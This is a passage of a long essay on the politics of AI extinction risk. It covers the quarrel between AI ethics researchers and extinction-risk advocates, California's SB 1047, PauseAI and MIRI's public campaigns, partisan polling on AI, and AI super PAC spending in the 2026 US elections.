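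Those worried about extinction replied that the ethics researchers had dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. If the possibility was real, they said, working only on present harms was like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also resented critics for calling their concerns a fetish and a pseudo-religion, mocking language models as "spicy autocorrect", and tracing the whole subject to racism or eugenics.

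These lists exaggerate the hostility, because they describe stereotypes that the article then disputes. It traces most of the quarrel to one factual disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI. The two camps agreed that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and could have supported many of the same rules on audits and reporting.

Differences in manners made things worse. People worried about extinction from AI went to ethics conferences and asked researchers directly why they dismissed the danger. Such questions are normal on LessWrong, but the researchers felt interrogated. The LessWrong community had spent years learning to argue well among its own members and had little practice with people who did not share its customs.

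A more serious charge was that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investors and recruits. Baum had noted in 2018 that a company could profit from expressing concern. But the danger could still be real even if companies gain from talking about it, and they had nothing to gain from stopping for six months.

People on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously, so the division did not follow party lines. It was closer to the tribal quarrel that a LessWrong member had noticed in 2012, but it had a much larger audience.

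### A coalition in California

In 2024 the two camps worked together on Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California. The bill applied to developers of the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and publish safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency.

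The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction; Encode, a youth organization that had started out fighting biased algorithms in criminal justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members feared that AI would copy their faces and voices, also supported the bill.

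The LessWrong reviewer worried about this kind of alliance, but the allies did not turn the bill into a law about jobs or copyright. It remained about catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The main concessions went to the industry. For example, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency after companies objected.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, while Musk supported it, so the fight did not follow party lines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

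Some activists concluded that moderation had gained them nothing. Since companies had fought even this bill so hard, they reasoned, campaigners should ask for a pause and try to make it politically possible. But a year later Newsom signed a narrower law by the same senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The coalition got part of what it wanted by asking for less, and nobody has shown that a more ambitious demand would have worked better.

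### Protesters and MIRI's new audience

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and it grew into a network of national groups that hold demonstrations and contact legislators. The protests have mostly been small. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, explained that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Her description seems to fit LessWrong users.

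In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, among them Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had found a one-day protest too easy to ignore. Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law.

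MIRI also began to address the public. After its leaders decided that technical research would come too late, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that came out in September 2025 with a media tour. MIRI had not mentioned any government body in its 2011 plan, but in 2026 it was one of 1,534 contributors to a United Nations consultation on AI, where it raised the problem of systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or correct.

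The audience was slow to become a movement. In 2026 one activist complained that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after the book. About as many people had answered LessWrong's survey in 2011.

### Too few advocates or too many

In July 2026, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI, argued for much more advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He wrote that the field already knows many useful safety measures, but companies don't apply them because nobody requires them to. He guessed that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

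He blamed this partly on the field's priorities, and cited a 2025 estimate that AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The estimate came from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, who counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time posts in research and 55.75 in advocacy.

The result depends heavily on who counts as an advocate, because many think tank employees write a report and then present it to congressional staff. Reclassifying 30 positions from research to advocacy would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates from 3.6 to 2. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, since his organization had failed to find enough funding. The head of CeSIA acknowledged having an interest too. Even a ratio of 2 would be a surprising choice for people who think the main obstacle is political, and Green-Lowe would prefer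 at least as many advocates as researchers.

He had the impression that funders finance new research organizations more readily than new advocacy groups, but he did not know why they had turned down the Center for AI Policy. Research is safer to fund because its worst likely result is wasted effort, whereas a bad campaign can do harm. He added that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, although officials often need to hear a message several times from different people. This may be changing, as a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found that their top priorities were advocacy, policy and governance.

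Many organizations that did reach officials avoided the subject of extinction. About ten groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation and named no specific risk in it, because they feared that officials would stop reading. Most of these groups had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign the submission. But CeSIA had itself once removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which its head now considers a mistake.

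He first illustrated the silence with the UN consultation, where only one submission contained the word "takeover". A reader then had an AI model check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or a similar concern. He accepted the correction but pointed out that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything comparable. Officials therefore seem to hear more about the danger than his keyword search indicated, though in milder language.

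He also addressed the old norm in his essay, writing that politics is the mind-killer "only because smart people disengage from it". Others who share this view say that the community lost years to its aversion to politics. It is hard to establish how many, because the reasons that Open Philanthropy gave in 2016 and that Grace heard in 2022 were mostly about bad laws, AI races and relations with AI researchers, rather than an aversion to politics. The effect is easier to see in the shortage of people. He estimated that perhaps five people in France were meeting policymakers and journalists about these risks. One would expect such a shortage after more than a decade of recruiting mainly mathematicians and programmers.

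He conceded that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyberattacks than all the campaigners together. If events persuade officials better than meetings do, advocates matter less, which is another difficulty for his argument. He answered that officials who have not already heard the arguments draw narrow conclusions from such events. The officials he met worried only about hacking, and some asked whether it was all hype.

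The policy writer Anton Leicht argued the opposite in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before MIRI's book came out. Leicht wants more safety policy but thinks a mass movement would make it harder to get. Movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI would attract few people, so organizers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those causes could then take over the movement.

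Leicht also fears for existing support. He believes the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators thought the public opposition was genuine. If a few wealthy donors had visibly paid to organize it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls and letters as fake. He thinks protesters who go too far would also damage the reputation of experts who advise officials, particularly if the same donors fund both. He prefers separate organizations for particular groups and issues, and gives Encode as an example.

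The point about changing demands is good, but it applies mainly to technical thresholds. A demand such as "Do not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe" would not go out of date with each new model. The point about fake support is a reason for campaigners to be open about who funds them, and it would apply equally to the narrow groups he recommends if the same donors funded those.

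The evidence on whether radical protest helps or harms a movement is mixed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the public disliked Insulate Britain's blockades of major roads, but that the protests made home insulation a much more prominent issue and moderate groups then won policy changes. She added that violence can bring down a whole movement. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, and he doubts that it could in this case.

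Rogers also mentioned people who want to keep the public out because they fear the issue would become polarized. PauseAI US shares that fear but still wants the public involved. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, who began his career in environmental policy, pointed to the political split over climate change and said "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs". He proposes welcoming anyone who supports a pause, whatever their politics, and addressing both parties. This is close to what the research on climate opinion recommends.

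Working quietly with officials also risks politicizing AI safety, because the resulting policy is publicly tied to a politician even when the briefings are private. Safety advocates helped shape President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their tests, and President Trump rescinded it. Some in the field now argue that working through one party's administration did more to turn Republicans against AI safety than any protest did. Green-Lowe had urged colleagues to insist on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order can't have.

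Others have tried to combine the advantages of private persuasion and public campaigning. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a public statement. He did this openly and without a mass movement. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to stronger ones. Grace had suggested in 2022 that someone should help worried researchers organize. Steven Byrnes, whom she quoted, expected at the time that a push for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. The letter does not show what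 most AI researchers think, because the signatories may have been more worried than their colleagues and some had probably joined their companies to work on safety. But after three years of public campaigning, more than a thousand people in the industry were still willing to ask the government for help.

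## Whether AI risk has divided the American parties

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government for help without siding with either party. Voters had become more divided by party, and several polls in 2026 found Democrats clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. Democrats and Republicans differed less on whether AI might escape human control, and votes in Congress and campaign money mostly did not follow party lines.

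### Worry about AI in general

A few years earlier, Republicans had been the more worried party. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that concern among Democrats rose steadily from 31% in 2021, while concern among Republicans fell after 2023. Overall concern barely changed after 2023. It was 52% both that year and in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

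Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens about government efforts to regulate AI. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development in May. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about it in September, and Labow (2026) summarizes that poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll on how serious AI's risks are.

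| Date | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| May 2026 | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
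| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Only the two Pew rows use the same question, so the table can't show exactly how fast the gap grew. The two questions about pace are similar, and the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September than in May, while the Democratic figure was nearly the same. This is consistent with Republicans following President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI ten days before the September poll began. But part of the difference could come from sampling, since YouGov recruits volunteers and AP-NORC draws a random sample.

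The question about regulation also measures approval of the president, because asking in 2026 whether the government has done too little means asking about Trump's government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests how much this matters. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, a 29-point shift in the gap between the parties.

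The parties' opinions of AI companies have also diverged, which is harder to explain by a change of president alone. Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats distrusted the companies in 2024, but by 2026 distrust was 12 points higher among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports the same pattern in a poll on corporate reputations, and notes that Trump's administration had promoted AI in the meantime.

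Some questions about AI hardly divide the parties. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails for the industry, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. "Guardrails" is a vague and appealing word, and the group wanted this result, so other polls would probably not find a gap much smaller than five points.

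The parties divided over AI faster than they did over climate change. The gap between them on AI was about 22 points within four years of ChatGPT's release, while the gap on global warming took from 1988 until about 2006 to get that wide. But the parties now disagree about far more subjects than they did in 1990, so they are probably more divided on any new subject from the start than they would have been then.

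A person's view on AI is still a poor predictor of their party. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly has a 58% chance of being a Democrat. In 2010, someone who thought the effects of global warming had begun had a 71% chance of being a Democrat.

### Belief that AI could end humanity

The early AI risk community's fear was about catastrophe, but polls rarely break down belief in catastrophe by party. In one YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

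AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This agreement is encouraging but easy to reach, since nobody campaigns for AI that humans can't control. The parties might well disagree about a law meant to guarantee that control.

The share of all Americans who say AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. YouGov (2025) found that 37% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race in March 2025, and 43% of 1,112 people were in June. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% told the Politico Poll in September 2026 that there was a real possibility AI could destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008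 registered voters called extinction likely a few months earlier. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could sensibly call extinction a real possibility and also say it's unlikely.

Jain's poll also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, while a quarter thought extinction likely but left AI out. A belief that people care about so little can't yet be a sign of party loyalty, and a popular politician could probably change it easily.

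Party already matters more when people are asked what the country should do, as happened with climate change. In the Politico Poll, respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China.

### Votes on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, a small part of which was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The vote was 215 to 214, and no Democrat voted in favor. Because the vote was on the whole bill, it doesn't show that the parties were divided over AI. The Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill because of it.

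The Senate's 99-to-1 vote on 1 July 2025 is better evidence because it concerned only the moratorium. The vote adopted an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that removed the moratorium from the bill. Polls that summer gave no reason to expect a party split either, since Pew had just found the two parties equally concerned about AI.

Climate policy shows that the parties can divide on an issue even after a lopsided vote. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to limit emissions. The Senate's 2025 vote on AI is more favourable to advocates of AI safety than the 1997 vote was to advocates of climate action, because it supported letting states keep regulating AI.

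Several state AI bills have met resistance within the party that proposed them. California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, promoted an "AI bill of rights" in 2026. His party controlled the legislature, but the bill did not pass, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### Party leaders from 2023 to the autumn of 2026

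At first, politicians of both parties wanted to act on AI risk. In September 2023 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Biden's executive order on AI followed a month later and gave Republicans a specific policy to oppose. Their party platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

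By then the phrase "AI safety" had become ambiguous. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how it came to cover chatbots that spread hate speech or misinformation as well as machines that might wipe out humanity. When companies restricted what their chatbots could say, many on the right saw left-wing censorship, and Elon Musk argued that a safe AI would tell the truth even when it was politically incorrect. Republicans who came to dislike the phrase for this reason did not thereby reject any argument about extinction. Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024.

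As president, Trump took a different position. The Associated Press reported that he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026. He had used the same word for global warming. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Trump objected that slowing down would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

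On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (His administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

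Amodei wanted much more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would suit the companies and hold back their competitors. AI ethics researchers, many of them on the left, had made a related complaint in 2023, accusing companies of profiting from talk of extinction.

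Republican voters who looked to Trump for guidance on AI risk that autumn would have received mixed signals, whereas Republican politicians had given them a more consistent message on climate change. Democrats had no one who championed AI risk as Al Gore had championed climate change. The best-known politician on their side to warn of extinction was Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with them, and the governor of California, their largest state, had vetoed the state's strictest AI bill.

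A proper test of whether such signals change minds would describe the same rule to everyone, such as outside testing of new models, but tell some people that Trump supports it and others that leading Democrats do. If the gap between the parties depended on which name people heard, voters would be following their leaders. Published experiments of this kind on AI risk are hard to find. The closest substitute is Pew's result on trust in government, where the parties switched positions after the presidency passed from one to the other. This suggests that party attachment strongly affects how people judge AI policy, but it is little evidence about whether it affects their belief that AI is dangerous.

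### Money and the elections of 2026

Most of the organized money came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) describes both in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network runs one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

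Leading the Future had an early financial advantage. It and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to WYSU (2026). But by late June, groups in favour of safety rules had spent more on races than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of that month.

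The largest fight was inside the Democratic Party. In the June primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an ally. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), primary candidates elsewhere who wanted safety rules were also "far from silenced".

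After that, the committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. In the close races where AI committees did spend money, most of the Republicans they helped lost. These are the main examples from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

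| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from the same alliance | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
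| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; later $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
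| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", so AI was clearly an issue there. In most other races, the effect of AI can't be separated from the national swing that gave Democrats control of Congress. The network that wants stricter rules and the one that wants looser rules both funded candidates who lost, Marques and Graham respectively. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres contributed to the Democratic victories. That anger extended beyond Democrats, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

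This money did not divide by party the way fossil fuel money did. In July, Public First announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress. Both networks also helped Byron Donalds, a Republican, in his campaign for governor of Florida. Leading the Future funded a committee that supported him, and Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws.

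There were some early signs of partisan sorting. By March, Leading the Future had supported only Republicans in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it. Republican voters learn from advertisements like this to see AI regulation as a goal of the left. The advertisement cost little and the candidate it supported lost, but a larger campaign with the same message could make AI risk a partisan issue, as the early community feared.

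### Parties, factions or the public against the companies

Polls from September 2026 show the parties dividing over AI, with Democrats distrusting the companies and the government while Republicans become less concerned. Still, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, and 53% wanted more regulation. By comparison, only 29% of Republicans in 2010 thought the effects of climate change had begun.

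Politicians look more divided within their parties than between them. Hawley, Blackburn, DeSantis and Steve Bannon want states to be able to regulate AI, which Sacks fought to prevent. On the left, some share Sanders's fear of extinction, while others think AI is mainly a swindle that doesn't work very well. Such factions can last for years, but Republicans who oppose a president of their own party risk losing their primaries. Bob Inglis lost his after he proposed a carbon tax.

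Sledge's article describes a conflict between the public and the industry. The ballot measures fit this description well, as does the AP-NORC poll, in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small edge. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. But the industry is not united, since Anthropic spent money opposing OpenAI's allies and the heads of both companies asked for a slowdown. The public's anger is also mostly about jobs, electricity and data centres, and a company could address much of it without making a dangerous model safer.

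It is even less clear whether other countries are dividing by party. Seismic, a foundation that studies how to involve the public in AI policy, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that women and poorer people were considerably more worried about AI than men and richer people. They suggest that people who feel the system works against them see AI as part of that system. If so, populist parties on the left or the right could take up the issue, and the division might be quite different from the American one. In Canada, members of several parties signed ControlAI's statement on AI risk, which is mild evidence that partisanship isn't inevitable.

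### Advice on avoiding a partisan split

The 2026 elections made support from both parties more important. Until January 2029, a federal AI law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress, and from January 2027 it will also need Democratic votes. People who want such a law disagree about how to keep both parties willing to pass it.

One LessWrong contributor accepts that AI safety requires politics, including laws and treaties, but advises its advocates to keep quiet about every other cause. He imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit Earth in 2035, and who posts about housing rules between her television appearances. People will wonder how serious the asteroid can be, and anyone who dislikes her views on housing will have a reason to ignore it. He thinks climate activists did speak out on other causes, which confirmed Republican suspicions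 that concern about the climate was part of a left-wing package.

The advice is easy to follow and resembles Yudkowsky's original warning about unnecessary political examples. It would probably achieve less than its author hopes, because the research on climate opinion attributes more influence to politicians than to activists' remarks on other subjects. A critic in the same discussion thought bipartisan caution had been a mistake. He argued that people who were "allergic to the left" had gone to work for AI companies and helped them race, and that if they had joined the left, they would have been more suspicious of commercial motives. Others answered that much of the left doesn't believe AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous.

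A second approach is to give each party its own reasons to care. An EA Forum contributor recommends joint statements by experts from both parties, early access for journalists of different political leanings and yearly briefings for both parties in Congress. He also suggests staying on neutral terms with the AI ethics community, which many people associate with the left. For conservatives, advocates could emphasize national security or the right of states to make their own laws, as Public First did for Donalds. Telling Trump's voters that AI matters because of China is the most tempting argument but also the most hazardous, because it may get money for safety research but also strengthens the case for racing.

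Other advocates want allies with different grievances. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who expects large protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for organizations that want to involve the public, but their result is consistent with the finding that 6% of voters rank AI among their top issues.

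In the same article, Anton Leicht repeats his warning that other causes would take over such a movement. He has a point, since a law to protect jobs or children can pass without mentioning loss of control of AI. Advocates can reduce this danger by asking their allies to support a specific safety clause from the start, as the coalition behind SB 1047 did with a bill about catastrophic harm.

Their choice of allies will also affect partisanship. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers but disagreed more about environmental harm. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* also found a nine-point gap between the parties on whether AI will do more to hurt than help the environment. A campaign with truck drivers who fear for their jobs is therefore less likely to divide the parties than one with environmental groups.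 A campaign with opponents of data centres could be more divisive if they talk about emissions than if they talk about electricity bills.
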